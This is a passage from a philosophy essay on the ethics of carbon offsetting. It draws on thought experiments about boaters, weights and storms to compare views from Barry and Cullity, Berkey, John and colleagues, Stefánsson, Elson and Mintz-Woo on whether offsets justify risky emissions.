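When A only extracts, he doesn't stop Ned, so Ned's 100 units stay in the baseline. Barry and Cullity's view therefore permits A to extract 100 units but forbids him to combine the two methods, even though the combination is no more burdensome for him and is better for the town. This seems a serious problem for their view. Berkey notes that they suggest at one point that forestalling might be justified if it is necessary to reduce the overall risk. But he adds that they also discuss a case where someone reduces the overall risk by forestalling another person's risk, and they deny that this is enough to justify the risk he imposes himself.

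They could reply that the townspeople would gladly agree to the mixed option, and that nobody can complain of a risk he has accepted to avoid a larger one. That reply might work for a small town, but it wouldn't help much with climate change, since nobody can ask everyone at risk what they would prefer.

### Berkey's minimum price

Berkey's own condition requires the agent to spend at least as much on offsetting as it would cost to offset the whole risk by sequestering, and to spend it on whatever combination of sequestering and forestalling leaves the people at risk safest. If the extractor costs $100 and Ned wants $50, A has to pay Ned and also buy $50 of extraction. If each costs $100, A may apparently choose either. If there are no extractors, A can't meet the condition however much he spends, so he has to stay ashore.

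These verdicts are more attractive than those of the Attributional Baseline, but Berkey's rationale doesn't quite fit his condition. A family cooking on a smoky stove because it can't afford a better one presumably does nothing wrong, so Craig isn't taking advantage of anyone's wrongdoing if he buys the family a new stove. Berkey's condition, as stated, still requires Craig to spend as much as Amy's trees would cost, but the rationale gives no reason for that requirement here.

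Berkey could limit the condition to cases where the other person intends something wrong, but then it would permit too much. Suppose Ned needs his boat to take a sick child to hospital. A pays for a helicopter instead, then takes his own boat out for fun. Ned planned nothing wrong, yet A still seems to act wrongly. The Attributional Baseline gives the right result here, because it leaves out Ned's trip whatever his reason for it. Exploitation therefore can't be the whole explanation. Berkey's other point, that A is doing something nobody may do for fun, seems to explain more.

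The condition is also very demanding when applied to greenhouse gases. Berkey assumes for the sake of argument that people may not produce luxury emissions, roughly those beyond what their basic needs require, without offsetting them. Most people who produce such emissions don't offset them, which leaves the cheapest offsets to the few who do. If everyone offset, providers would have to turn to more expensive methods, and the price would rise dramatically, even though people would probably emit less. So someone who pays today's price saves money because of other people's wrongdoing, even if he offsets only by planting trees. Berkey concludes that this person has to spend what sequestering would cost if everyone who produced luxury emissions offset them.

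*Climate harms* (Cullity 2019) gave a price of $10 to $15 a tonne for offsets. Berkey thinks it is difficult to estimate even roughly what the price would be if everyone bought them. Suppose it would be $150. Someone who emits 10 tonnes would then owe $1,500, enough to remove 100 tonnes at $15 a tonne.

Removing ten tonnes at the right time would cancel the risk the person has imposed, and removing the other 90 reduces risks that other people have imposed. The requirement to remove those 90 comes entirely from the idea that we mustn't profit from other people's wrongdoing, and we don't usually apply this idea so strictly. If most rich people wrongly give nothing to charity, those who do give can still use the cheapest ways of saving a life, but a donor doesn't seem to owe more for that reason. Berkey could answer that an emitter, unlike a donor, needs the offset to justify something he does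 to others. Even so, it is unclear why the emitter should have to hand over all the money he saves.

### "Someone else would have done it anyway"

A can have an excuse of this kind without paying anyone. Suppose only one boat is for hire this afternoon, and Ned will take it if A doesn't. A takes it, and the river carries 600 units, as it would have anyway. A meets the Standard Baseline but fails the Attributional one. Berkey would condemn him too, because he has spent nothing on offsetting.

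The best-known example of the excuse that someone else will do it anyway comes from Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist with a family to support and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the post will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the work with more enthusiasm. Williams says that a utilitarian must tell George to take the job. He thinks this leaves out the important idea that each of us has a special responsibility for what he does himself.

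If George took the job, he might say that his taking it made no difference to the research, or that the research wasn't his doing. These claims are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other. Franz, the SS officer whom Hans would have replaced, made no difference to how much his prisoner suffered, but the torture was certainly Franz's doing. Conversely, if A could have paid Ned to stay at home and didn't, A made a difference of 100 units to the river, but releasing the toxin was Ned's doing. George's colleague has given him some evidence that he would make no difference, but none that the research wouldn't be George's doing.

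Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) is mainly about whether an act makes a difference. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. Later, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of a hundred plates. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover argues that we should count a tiny harm as a fraction of a larger one rather than as nothing. This doesn't resolve George's case, because someone else will do the work if he turns down the job, whereas a bandit who stays at home leaves the villagers a hundred more beans.

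A similar confusion affects an argument about emissions. Cullity considers that climate harm may increase in steps, so that most emissions do nothing and a few trigger an extra storm or epidemic. He notes that someone might object that no individual emission makes a difference, because whenever one triggers a step, another would have triggered it a moment later. Suppose every 1,000 tonnes produce one more storm, and yours is the thousandth tonne. If you hadn't emitted it, the next person's tonne would have triggered the storm. But that person emits their tonne whether or not you emit yours, so they replace you only as the trigger. Without your tonne, the total is one tonne lower from then on, and every later storm is also delayed by one tonne. When people finally stop emitting, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the missing tonne leaves the total just short of triggering the last storm.

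Ned, by contrast, takes the hire boat only if A leaves it, and A can rarely be certain what Ned would have done. If A's evidence suggests a 60% chance that Ned would have taken the boat, the expected amount of toxin without A's trip is 500 + 0.6 × 100 = 560 units. A has therefore added 40 units by the Standard Baseline, or 0.4 of an expected death.

Suppose the replacement is certain. Budolfson, who also argues against Glover's views on collective action, thinks that in a sense we needn't do something we know to be both burdensome and futile. This principle would help George, who would lose a lot by refusing. It helps A less, since he would only miss an afternoon on the river. The principle must also have limits, because otherwise it would excuse Franz if staying at home would have ruined his career. It seems much easier to accept as a reason for not helping someone than as a reason for harming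 them.

If George's colleague is right about the other candidate, refusing the job would lead to more harm than taking it. A could be in the same position if his trip released only 60 units while Ned's would release 100. He might then claim to be sparing the town 40 units, but he could spare it all 100 by hiring the boat and leaving it at the dock. George has no equally good option, although he could perhaps take the job and work as slowly as he dares.

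### The paradox of deontology

Williams's idea that each person is specially responsible for what he does is harder to defend when a refusal leads to more harm of the same kind. *The Paradox of Deontology* (Bruns 2021) gives an example in which you could murder your rich uncle and give his money to charity. If you don't, James will murder his two uncles, who are each half as rich, for the same purpose. A constraint against murder forbids you to kill your uncle, and most people who accept the constraint would say it still does if James were going to murder five. But it seems odd for a rule against murder to forbid a murder that would reduce the total number of murders.

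Bruns thinks this paradox contains two puzzles. The first, which he calls the rationality paradox, is that whatever makes murder wrong also seems to make fewer murders preferable to more, so it looks irrational to insist on more. We can escape this by finding a value that reducing the number of murders wouldn't promote. But then we face the value paradox, which is that it seems inappropriate to care about that value when several people are about to die.

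On an agent-based answer, morality gives each of us a special concern with our own conduct, so avoiding wrongdoing yourself takes priority over preventing other people's. You may still stop James in other ways, and accepting this answer doesn't mean approving of what he does. Bruns grants that it might solve the rationality paradox, since you can't achieve the aim of not murdering anyone by murdering your uncle. But he doesn't think it solves the value paradox, because James's uncles would have good reason to complain that you were worrying about your own record while he killed them.

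The agent-based answer also faces a problem when all the murders would be yours. Suppose you have planted a bomb that will kill five people, and you can stop it only by killing a sixth. If your concern should be to commit as few murders as possible, you should kill him. Most people who accept the constraint think you may not. Defenders of the agent-based answer can avoid this by saying that you should be concerned with what you do now rather than with your lifetime total, but that makes the concern look even narrower.

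Bruns adopts a victim-based answer from Frances Kamm, which appeals to the status of the people who might die. On this view, they are inviolable, meaning that others may not harm them in certain ways even to prevent more harm of the same kind. Your uncle and James's uncles have this status equally. If you were permitted to murder your uncle to save James's, none of the three would have it, since anyone could be killed for the same sort of reason. So killing your uncle could save the lives of James's uncles, but it couldn't defend their status.

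This answer raises its own value paradox, because James's uncles might well prefer being alive to being inviolable. If others were permitted to kill someone to save them, the uncles would have another kind of importance, which Bruns calls saveability, and it isn't obvious why inviolability should matter more. Bruns's own view is that our moral standing takes priority over what might happen to us. He defends this at length but doesn't expect it to convince a committed utilitarian.

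### Exchanging one harm for one

Suppose James is going to murder only one uncle, and will spare him if you murder yours. There will be one murder either way, so the constraint no longer requires you to let more people die, and much of the paradox disappears. Someone who only counted murders would be indifferent. The agent-based answer, which appeals to your responsibility for your own acts, and the victim-based answer, which appeals to your uncle's status, both forbid you to kill him. If these reasons forbid killing him to save two people, they also forbid killing him to save one.

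In Boating and Buying Off, the same people are at risk whether Ned or A goes boating. On the agent-based answer, A still acts wrongly, because he is responsible for the 100 units he releases, regardless of what Ned would have done. This reasoning is very close to that behind the Attributional Baseline. But it doesn't by itself explain why extraction should count in A's favour when paying Ned does not, since A does both. One would have to add that staying at home is something Ned does, even if A pays him to.

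A defender of the victim-based answer can say that the townspeople have a claim against anyone exposing them to this much risk for fun. Ned would have violated that claim, and stopping him doesn't give A a right to violate it. Berkey similarly describes their complaint as being that A does something nobody may do in the circumstances. The complaint is strong because A can still stay ashore after paying Ned, and the river will then carry only 500 units.

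The victim-based answer is much weaker if someone will go boating whatever A does. Suppose the hire firm sends its boat out every afternoon, with either A or Ned in it, and the river will carry 600 units either way. On the agent-based answer, A should still stay ashore. A defender of the victim-based answer can say that A would violate the townspeople's claim, but if A stays ashore, Ned will violate the same claim to the same extent, so nobody in the town would gain anything. Carlsmith's objection, that the people involved have no reason to care about the difference, seems hardest to answer here.

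George is in much the same position if his colleague is right. Anyone who thinks George must refuse the job, and not just that he may, probably has to give an agent-based reason. They then have to accept that refusing would keep George from contributing to the harm himself but wouldn't protect anyone. If the other candidate would work harder, George's refusal would also leave the weapons' future victims worse off.

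## When the offset protects different people

In the river cases so far, the offset protects the same people who bear the added risk. Barry and Cullity change this in Two Rivers, where a boater goes out on one river and runs his extractor in another, and each river supplies a different town's drinking water. If both rivers carried 500 units of toxin beforehand, the first now carries 600 and the second 400. The total number of expected deaths is unchanged, but the first town can expect one more and the second one fewer.

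Barry and Cullity seem right to doubt that the boater can justify the risk to the first town by pointing to what he has done for the second. But carbon offsets may be more like Two Rivers than like the case with an extractor in the boater's own river, since the people a flight harms may not be the people the new trees protect.

### Four kinds of offsetting

John and colleagues classify offsets by whom they help and how. They define offsetting a harmful act as doing a separate act that is at least as beneficial as the first is harmful, with the intention of making the first permissible. Hiroki prevented the harm by catching the brick he had dropped over Gemma's foot. If the brick had landed and broken a bone, he could have compensated her by paying her hospital bills and helping her around the house. He could instead have given the money to charity, which would not have compensated Gemma.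 John and colleagues call a donation to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet on-target, because it would avert a similar harm to other people, and a donation to UNICEF off-target, because it would benefit other people in a different way.

They argue that on standard theories with constraints, only preventing the harm makes the original act permissible. Hiroki owes Gemma compensation because he has wronged her, so paying it can hardly show that he did nothing wrong. Helping someone else seems even less likely to show that. They mention one exception, from Victor Tadros, in which two wrongdoers can each compensate the other's victim more efficiently than their own, and may have to do so. But both victims are still compensated, and the original acts are still wrong.

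John and colleagues give an example of an on-target offset that clearly fails. Marvin, who enjoys arson, burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for better fire safety in poor countries, which prevents at least as many similar deaths. They compare him with Nikita, who flies from London to Thailand on holiday and pays for trees that will capture at least as much greenhouse gas as her flight emits. They assume her flight would be wrong without the trees. If the trees prevent the harm her emissions would cause, she is like Hiroki catching the brick, but if they only protect other people, she seems to have the same defence as Marvin.

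### What a flight does to the weather

Broome and MacAskill group Nikita with Hiroki because the trees leave the atmosphere with no more gas than if she had stayed at home. John and colleagues reply that the weather is chaotic. They quote the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who says that small differences in the broad pattern of the weather tend to double in about three days, and that differences in finer details, such as the positions of single clouds, can double within hours. Adding several kilograms of carbon dioxide in one place and removing them in another is enough to start this process, though a butterfly's wings carry too little energy to do so.

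If a plane emits carbon dioxide over the Atlantic in May and new trees in the Congo Basin start absorbing the same amount in June, each starts its own series of changes in the weather, and the second series doesn't undo the first. Decades later, cyclones and heatwaves occur at different times and places than they would have without the flight and the trees, so some of the people they kill are different.

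In *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, Elson (2024) illustrates this with a flight from London to Montreal. Suppose your choice affects three people as follows, although nobody could know such facts.

| What you do | Jessica, 2027 | Sumaiya, 2057 | Alex, 2087 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | safe | tornado | safe |
| Fly without offsetting | tornado | safe | tornado |
| Fly and offset | tornado | safe | safe |

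Flying raises the number of tornadoes from one to two, and the offset brings it back to one. But the remaining tornado hits Jessica, who would have been safe if you had stayed at home, so the offset does not protect her. Broome pointed out in 2019 how sensitive the weather is, and Elson reports that Broome no longer holds his earlier view.

The preprint of John and colleagues' paper estimates that Nikita's flight would cause 0.0009 expected deaths this century without an offset, or about two weeks of lost life. Its inputs imply about 0.0014 deaths, or about three weeks. A round trip of 19,063 km, at one tonne of carbon dioxide for every 3,077 km, produces about 6.2 tonnes, and each tonne causes 2.26 × 10⁻⁴ expected deaths. Their argument would work with either number.

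These figures measure only how much harm the flight adds on average. The flight changes what happens to far more people than the figures reflect, because every later storm may form somewhere else. Capturing the gas can cancel the added harm, but it can't make the storms form where they would have without the flight. Changing where storms form is much less distinctive of flying than the added harm is, since much of what people do disturbs the air.

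John and colleagues consider the reply that Nikita doesn't harm the people in the path of these storms, because the route from her flight to their deaths is so indirect and unpredictable. In response, they imagine a hopelessly complicated machine with a button that, when pressed, kills a random person in a nearby town. If you pressed it, you would surely harm that person, even though nobody could trace how. They add that if unpredictability ruled out harm, nobody could do harm by emitting.

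This answer is convincing for emissions that aren't offset. But pressing the button adds a death, whereas flying and offsetting doesn't add one on average. A closer comparison would be a machine that will kill one random person anyway, with a button that changes who dies. It is much less obvious what is wrong with pressing that button.

### Duties to particular people

In *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, Stefánsson thinks that offsetting fails if it changes who suffers. He starts from Broome's view that the duty not to harm is a duty of justice, which we owe to each person separately. On this view, I can't satisfy my duty not to harm you by sparing your friend.

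He then describes two possible weather events. There is some chance that your flight causes a storm, E, which your offset would not prevent. There is also some chance that your offset prevents a different storm, F. The people in the path of E are not the people in the path of F, so if your flight causes E, you have harmed them, and sparing F's victims doesn't help them. The argument works best for storms that come before the trees have had any effect. After that, the offset also disturbs the weather, and it may move E as well. (In a fuller version of Elson's example, buying the offset shifts the early tornado from Jessica to someone called Will.)

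Stefánsson allows for exceptions. Suppose you are about to go for a Sunday drive when you notice that your neighbour is about to drive the same route in a similar car. If you pay him to stay at home, any harm you prevent may be the same harm you would otherwise have caused. This offset comes closest to protecting the right people, but it is a case of forestalling, which Barry and Cullity reject for another reason.

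If offsetting doesn't satisfy a duty to anyone in particular, Stefánsson sees little reason to spend money on it rather than on something more effective. He takes the lifetime emissions of an average American to be 1,200 tonnes, which the cheapest charities could offset for about $6,000. Offsetting them would save between six months and seven years of life in total. The same money given to a malaria charity could be expected to save one or two lives, mostly of young children, adding over 57 years of life for each person saved.

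One might object that people should fix what they have broken. Stefánsson answers that if I break Abel's window, I owe it to Abel to fix it, and mending Beatrice's bicycle instead wouldn't meet that obligation. An emitter hasn't broken anything that belongs to the atmosphere. If she owes repairs, she owes them to the people whose bodies or property she has damaged, and planting trees doesn't repair that damage.

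Maheshwari (2022) replies in *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* that offsetting may prevent some, though perhaps not all, of the risks we impose on particular people. We would then satisfy some of our duties to them, which would give us a stronger reason to offset than to donate elsewhere. Barry and Cullity argue more generally that if you can do something with or without a serious risk to others, you can't justify the risky way by giving the money you save to a good cause. A driver with worn brakes can't defend himself by saying that he gave the repair money to a malaria charity. This seems a good reply, provided that the offset removes the risk.

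### Shaking the bag

Barry and Cullity think an offset can justify conduct even when it protects different people, because they judge conduct ex ante, by each person's chances of harm before anyone knows the outcome. Stefánsson's objection is mostly ex post, since it concerns who actually suffers.

Barry and Cullity illustrate the difference with a lottery. One of 100 people will suffer a harm, and a ball drawn from a bag will determine who. Each person has one ball, so each has a 1 in 100 chance of being harmed. If you shake the bag just before the draw, there is a 99 in 100 chance that the harm falls on someone who would otherwise have escaped it, but each person's chance is still 1 in 100. They say that you have imposed no risk on anyone, and that the same is true of someone who emits and buys enough offsets at the right times.

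They accuse Stefánsson of conflating two claims. Emitting and offsetting does make it more likely that someone will suffer a harm he would otherwise have avoided, but it doesn't follow that any particular person's chance of suffering harm goes up. The first claim is also true of pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing, which alters the timing of many drivers' journeys and probably affects who later has an accident. The second is true of what the boater does in Two Rivers, whom they now call Greg, because people on the first river become more likely to fall ill.

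Stefánsson anticipates a comparison like this when he discusses walks, which may also affect the weather. He replies that the danger from emissions is much better established, so we should be more confident that someone who emits and offsets harms somebody. But in the lottery you can be 99% confident that shaking the bag will make a different person suffer, and with more balls you could be even more confident. If confidence were the problem, shaking the bag would be worse than flying and offsetting. Stefánsson also mentions an argument by Mogensen and MacAskill that even a walk is very likely to harm someone in the long run. If so, he says, we can hardly ever satisfy the duty not to harm others, and emitters who offset can't either. That would support his conclusion, but only by making offsetting no worse than walking in this respect.

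Stefánsson and Willners continued the exchange in a paper that Elson quotes. They think a better model has two bags, each with a ball for every person in the world and some blanks. A person drawn from the harm bag suffers a harm, and a person drawn from the benefit bag receives a benefit. Drawing from both leaves the expected total unchanged, but the same person will almost never be drawn from both. Stefánsson and Willners conclude that there is strong moral reason not to draw. Barry and Cullity reply in *Another Shake of the Bag* that this misses the point of their example, because showing that an act may change who suffers doesn't show that it worsens anyone's prospect.

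Whether the two bags worsen anyone's prospect depends on what the benefit is. If the harm is a broken leg and the benefit is a holiday, everyone gets a slightly higher chance of each, and someone could reasonably refuse that exchange. But an offset prevents the same kind of harm that the flight causes, so nobody has to accept a new harm in return for an unrelated good. Suppose a storm will hit 10 of 1,000 people at random. A flight raises the number to 11, so each person's chance of being hit rises from 1% to 1.1%. If the offset then spares one of the 11 at random, each person's chance returns to 1%.

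Elson makes this point too, and adds that everyone could reasonably agree to the two draws beforehand, because no one would face a higher risk. If Jessica knew that the tornado would hit her, she could not reasonably agree without a very good reason. On his view, then, it matters a lot morally that we don't know who will suffer. Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, objects that not knowing your victims is a poor defence. He argues that this ignorance only adds a second injustice, because nobody can put the first one right.

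He is surely right that someone who flies without offsetting is not excused by the fact that his victims will never learn his name. But Elson isn't relying on the victims' ignorance alone. If the offset works as he supposes, Jessica's chances were no worse than if you had stayed at home, even if she later found out that your flight had moved the tornado. She could still complain that she was the one it hit, but it is harder to see what she could have asked you to do for her beforehand.

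### The mercenary

John and colleagues use an example to argue against judging only by people's chances. Carolina is a mercenary whom a repressive government has sent to kill civilians. She fires several rounds almost straight up, so that they will come down on a crowd in about 30 seconds and kill several people. Then she realises that killing civilians for money is appalling, and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd without knowing who will put it on. John and colleagues assume that the vest lowers each person's risk, from her bullets and her colleagues', by as much as her rounds raised it.

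If so, nobody in the crowd is more likely to die than before she arrived, but she has still clearly acted wrongly. John and colleagues conclude that restoring everyone's chances doesn't make a harmful act permissible. They also think the defender of carbon offsets can't treat Carolina as a special case, because her conduct has the same causal structure as Nikita's.

The example needs some changes to make it a fair comparison with Nikita's. A vest can save only its wearer, while the shooter's rounds will kill several people, so we can let her throw in enough vests to offset the harm. She also fires before she has any thought of helping. At that moment she intends to kill people and makes everyone's chances worse, which is enough to make the shooting wrong. In a fair comparison, she would plan from the start to throw the vests and would fire for some purpose other than killing.

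Even after these changes, Carolina seems to act very wrongly. This is a serious objection to the view that only equal chances matter. It doesn't directly refute Barry and Cullity, because their verdicts concern only the risks an agent imposes. She may act wrongly for another reason, most obviously because she kills people. We can therefore use Byrne's distinction between killing someone and merely raising his risk of death to condemn Carolina on principled grounds without condemning Nikita.

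John and colleagues say that Carolina would act just as wrongly if the crowd contained ten billion people and her bullets took a path as complicated as the one from emissions to deaths. But if the path were that sensitive, anyone who walked past could change whom a bullet hit. If we still blame Carolina and not the passers-by, we presumably do so because she supplied a bullet that was going to kill someone. It is less clear that Nikita supplies anything like that, since her gas goes into an atmosphere that was already producing storms.

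### Five conditions that cannot all hold

Consequentialists may not be able to justify Nikita's flight either. Many of them think that an act is permissible only if no available alternative would have better results. Nikita could have paid for the trees and stayed at home, which would have been better than paying for them and flying. If Nikita knows that she would donate only out of guilt about a flight, some consequentialists would compare flying and donating with doing neither, and the flight may then be permissible. John and colleagues mention this exception but think it rarely applies, because most people who offset could easily donate without booking a flight.

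Some other theory might still permit Nikita's flight, so John and colleagues look for a contradiction that would affect any theory. They list five conditions.

1. Minimal Offsetting: at least one act that would otherwise be impermissible becomes permissible if the agent follows it with an on-target offset that helps other people.
2. No Extreme Offsets: at least one impermissible act is such that no offset would make it permissible.
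3. Non-Arbitrariness: if some offset would make an act permissible, then some offset would also do this for any act that is only negligibly more seriously wrong.
4. Transitivity: if one impermissible act is at least as seriously wrong as a second, and the second is at least as seriously wrong as a third, then the first is at least as seriously wrong as the third.
5. Deontic Density: if one act is more seriously wrong than another by more than a negligible amount, there is a possible act that is strictly between them.

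The first condition requires that an offset can make some act permissible. Suppose that act is Nikita's flight. By density and transitivity, we can arrange a series of acts from the flight to Marvin's arson, each only negligibly worse than the one before. Non-arbitrariness then implies that some offset, perhaps a larger one, can make the second act permissible, and the same reasoning applies to each later act, up to the arson. The series could end with an act as terrible as we like, so an offset could make any act permissible, which contradicts the second condition.

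Strictly speaking, the fifth condition is too weak for this. Suppose the possible degrees of seriousness were all the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and all those above 3 up to 4. There would be another degree between any two, but no series of small steps would get from the lower group to the higher one. John and colleagues explain in a footnote that they mean to exclude large gaps, and the proof works once we add that requirement.

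They give up the first condition. On their view, Nikita may be obliged to pay for the trees once she has flown, but the flight is still wrong. They suspect that people confuse the thought that she ought to offset with the thought that, if she does, she has done nothing wrong. They may be right, and this confusion would explain why we feel that offsetters behave better than other passengers.

A defender of offsetting has to give up one of the other conditions. Giving up the second would permit Marvin to burn down houses, and denying transitivity seems desperate when the question is only how seriously wrong an act is. Rejecting the fifth is more tempting, because one could hold that murder is far worse than lesser wrongs, with no wrongs in between. John and colleagues reply that risky acts fall in between. An act with a 50% chance of being a murder seems less seriously wrong than a certain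 murder but worse than a minor wrong, and by varying the chance we can find acts at the other levels of seriousness between them.

The defender's best option is probably to give up non-arbitrariness. John and colleagues object that this would draw a sharp line between acts that are almost equally wrong. For example, a $10,000 donation to a workplace safety charity might make it permissible to break a colleague's arm, while no donation, however large, would make it permissible to break the arm very slightly more badly. That sounds absurd, but the objection depends on the assumption that the seriousness of a wrong determines whether it can be offset.

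Suppose a company emits a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 2.26 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per tonne, we could expect about 226,000 people to die, which is vastly worse than a broken arm. If the company captures the same amount as it goes along, it is fairly easy to believe that it has done nothing wrong. It is much harder to believe this of someone who breaks an arm and then gives money to charity. So offsets seem to work better for some kinds of wrong than for others, regardless of how serious the wrongs are. In a series of acts that leads from flights to arson, the kind of wrong must change at some point, and an offset may stop working there even if the acts on either side are almost equally serious.

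John and colleagues could build a series of acts, each combining some emissions with a slightly higher chance of killing someone directly than the one before. The defender can say that the offset deals with the emissions but does not change the chance of killing. Imposing that chance is permissible anyway when it is tiny, as it is on an ordinary drive. As the chance grows, the act eventually becomes slightly wrong, then more so. This implies a threshold between permissible and slightly wrong acts, but John and colleagues accept similar thresholds. They think that an otherwise wrongful act may be permissible if it is necessary to save some number of people, *n*, and impermissible but only slightly wrong if it would save *n* − 1.

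### Whether staying at home is the default

If Nikita stays at home, she will presumably heat her flat and drive to the shops, which will also affect where later storms form. Elson argues that, as a result, no distribution of storms is special. He gives the example of a teacher who learns that the air-conditioning unit above one student will explode, but can't warn anyone because saboteurs would then injure the whole class. If she knows which unit it is, she does William an injustice by asking him to swap seats with the student under it. If there is a unit above every seat and she doesn't know which will explode, shuffling the class doesn't change anyone's risk.

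Elson then changes the case to address the objection that she should leave the students where they chose to sit. The class is now in the middle of a game of musical chairs, and which student gets hurt depends on whether she stops the music now or in 30 seconds. Nobody has a right that she stop it at one time rather than the other. Elson thinks the atmosphere is like this, since everyone is always moving the storms around.

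Mintz-Woo replies that not emitting is still the default. Similarly, when you are deciding whether to buy a lottery ticket, keeping your money seems to be the default, even if you have been spending money all your life. He adds that many people who accept constraints will distinguish doing from allowing here. Someone who stays at home at most allows the storms to harm people, while someone who emits and offsets does harm.

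In his reply, also titled *Carbon Offsets and Concerns about Shifting Harms* (2024), Elson agrees that there is a baseline level of emissions and that a working offset returns us to it, but he denies that there is a baseline distribution of harm. He compares our position to that of someone who can't leave their money where it is and must choose between two investment accounts that offer similar returns but affect different people.

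This answers the lottery ticket example, but not quite the point about doing and allowing. Even someone who can't avoid affecting others can do more to them in some ways than in others. But Mintz-Woo applies the distinction too quickly. Someone who stays at home and bakes a cake uses energy and warms the air, and on Foot's account this starts a sequence of events just as a flight does. If changing who suffers a storm counts as doing harm, the baker does harm too. If it doesn't, we need another reason to say that the passenger who offsets does harm and the baker doesn't. The passenger's gas may contribute to a storm, but so may the baker's, and the passenger has removed as much gas as she added.

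Elson also argues that the objection to shifting harm would rule out too much. Making a bicycle to replace a car causes emissions that change who suffers, even if the bicycle reduces emissions in the long run. Going to a conference next year instead of this year also shifts harm. Mintz-Woo thinks a moderate view can avoid this result. On that view, we may shift harm only when doing so reduces the expected total. Making the bicycle is then permissible, but flying and offsetting is not, because the total stays the same.

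This may not achieve much. If Nikita emits 6.2 tonnes and captures 7, the total falls, and her holiday passes the same test as the bicycle. Mintz-Woo could demand a larger reduction, or require that the emissions be necessary for it. Nikita would fail the second requirement, since she could pay for the trees without flying, but so would many people who buy bicycles, since they could walk. He also describes his concern about shifting harm as perhaps only a tie-breaker, and visiting one's family is surely a good enough reason to break a tie the other way.

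Elson admits he would be a little hesitant to draw from the two bags for no reason. He attributes this to caution, since there are some respectable arguments that flying and offsetting is unjust and hardly any that staying at home is unjust. This seems sensible, but it gives us only a modest reason to stay at home.

### Early harm and late protection

Mintz-Woo's strongest objection is that a plane emits its gas at once, while trees take decades to absorb it. During those decades the atmosphere contains more gas than if the passenger had stayed at home, so people alive then face a higher risk. If the passenger pays for enough trees to leave the overall expected harm unchanged, people who live later must face a lower risk. This looks like Two Rivers, with earlier and later generations in place of the two towns. Elson concedes that flying and offsetting could then be unjust by his own standard.

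Barry and Cullity think the effect is too small to matter. They start from Broome's estimate that a lifetime of emissions shortens people's lives by a total of six months, with the harm spread over more than 1,000 years. If offsets lag behind emissions by a year on average, the uncancelled harm is about a thousandth of this, or about 4 hours. For comparison, they calculate that driving for 50 years in the United States takes about 80 hours of life from pedestrians under 20 alone.

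The result depends heavily on the lag. With a lag of 30 years, the same calculation would give 30/1,000 × 4,380 hours, or about 131 hours, which is more than the figure for driving. The calculation also assumes that the harm is spread evenly over the thousand years. If the next few decades are more dangerous than later centuries, a delay does more damage.

Elson replies that buying a ticket doesn't usually cause a flight, since the plane would have left anyway. A passenger mainly sends a signal to the airline, which may take years to change the number of flights, and an offset sends a similar signal to people who plant trees. So he doubts that the offset clearly comes later. Mintz-Woo points out that airlines adjust their prices to demand almost immediately, which affects other travellers' choices. Elson grants that the demand signal can travel quickly, but says an airline may respond with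 a sale instead of cancelling flights. He thinks it is hard to say how a small chance of a large saving soon compares, over a century, with a larger chance of a small saving over a long period.

Mintz-Woo seems to have the stronger argument. Even if the airline takes five years to respond, a tree needs much longer to grow. But the objection applies only to offsets that come too late. If someone had the gas captured before she flew, there would be less of it in the atmosphere until her flight, and afterwards the same amount as if she had done neither. So nobody's chances would be worse at any time. Most people who buy offsets can't easily arrange this. As Barry and Cullity note, they often buy certificates for trees already planted, and their money helps only by encouraging someone to plant more.

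## When someone else does the offsetting

In the first example, the factory left a stranger to clean the river, while the boaters and passengers in later examples mostly did the cleaning themselves or paid for it. To see what difference this makes, suppose that a third person, D, is standing by B's machine. The scale holds 7 lb. A adds 1 lb, D removes 1 lb, and C gets a 7 lb zap. C is no worse off than before A or D arrived, but whether A has an excuse seems to depend on why D removed the weight.

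### Four reasons for removing a weight

In Independent Removal, D has already decided to remove a weight because she feels sorry for C. If A had not acted, the scale would have ended at 6 lb. In Prompted Removal, D removes a weight only because A has added one, so the scale ends at 7 lb whether or not A acts. In Paid Removal, A pays D to remove a weight.

In Uncertain Removal, if A adds a weight, there is a 0.9 chance that D will remove one and a 0.1 chance that D won't bother. The expected weight is then 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 7.1 lb, compared with 7 lb if A does nothing.

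Suppose also that D always removes one of the weights that were there before A came, so A's own weight is still on the scale when the machine fires.

| Version | Counterfactual account | Causal account | A's net contribution | Added to the Standard Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Removal | A harms C by 1 lb | A contributes to C's pain | +1 lb | 7 − 6 = 1 lb |
| Prompted Removal | No harm | A contributes to C's pain | +1 lb | 7 − 7 = 0 lb |
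| Paid Removal | No harm | A contributes to C's pain | 0 lb if paying D counts as A's decrease, otherwise +1 lb | 7 − 7 = 0 lb |
| Uncertain Removal | Harm of 1 lb if D does nothing, otherwise none | A contributes to C's pain | +1 lb | 7.1 − 7 = 0.1 lb expected |

Deigan gives verdicts on cases where A adds or swaps weights herself, and Barry and Cullity designed their baseline for cases involving boaters. The table applies their definitions to D, so its verdicts are inferences, not claims these philosophers have made.

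All four tests count against A in Independent Removal. C was about to get some relief, and A has deprived him of it. The tests disagree about Prompted Removal. There, C gets exactly the zap he would have got without A, but A has put a weight on the scale and taken none off.

Paid Removal is the version most like real carbon offsetting. Baras mentions an average American who emits more than 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and could offset it for $210. That person pays someone else instead of planting trees, and if this didn't count as making the decrease oneself, hardly anyone would have offset a flight.

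Deigan seems willing to count some payments as offsetting. He suggests that a meat buyer might lower demand by paying other people not to buy meat. The buyer would need to know that the other person was really going to buy the meat, that the payment will stop him, that he will not buy something equally objectionable instead, and that he did not plan the purchase in the hope of being paid to cancel it. Something like the last condition applies to D, who could load the scale herself so that someone would pay her to unload it. Deigan is "somewhat skeptical", however, that preventing other people's emissions is enough to offset one's own, and leaves that question for elsewhere. This doubt does not apply to paying D to take off a weight that is already there, so A's net contribution in Paid Removal seems to be zero.

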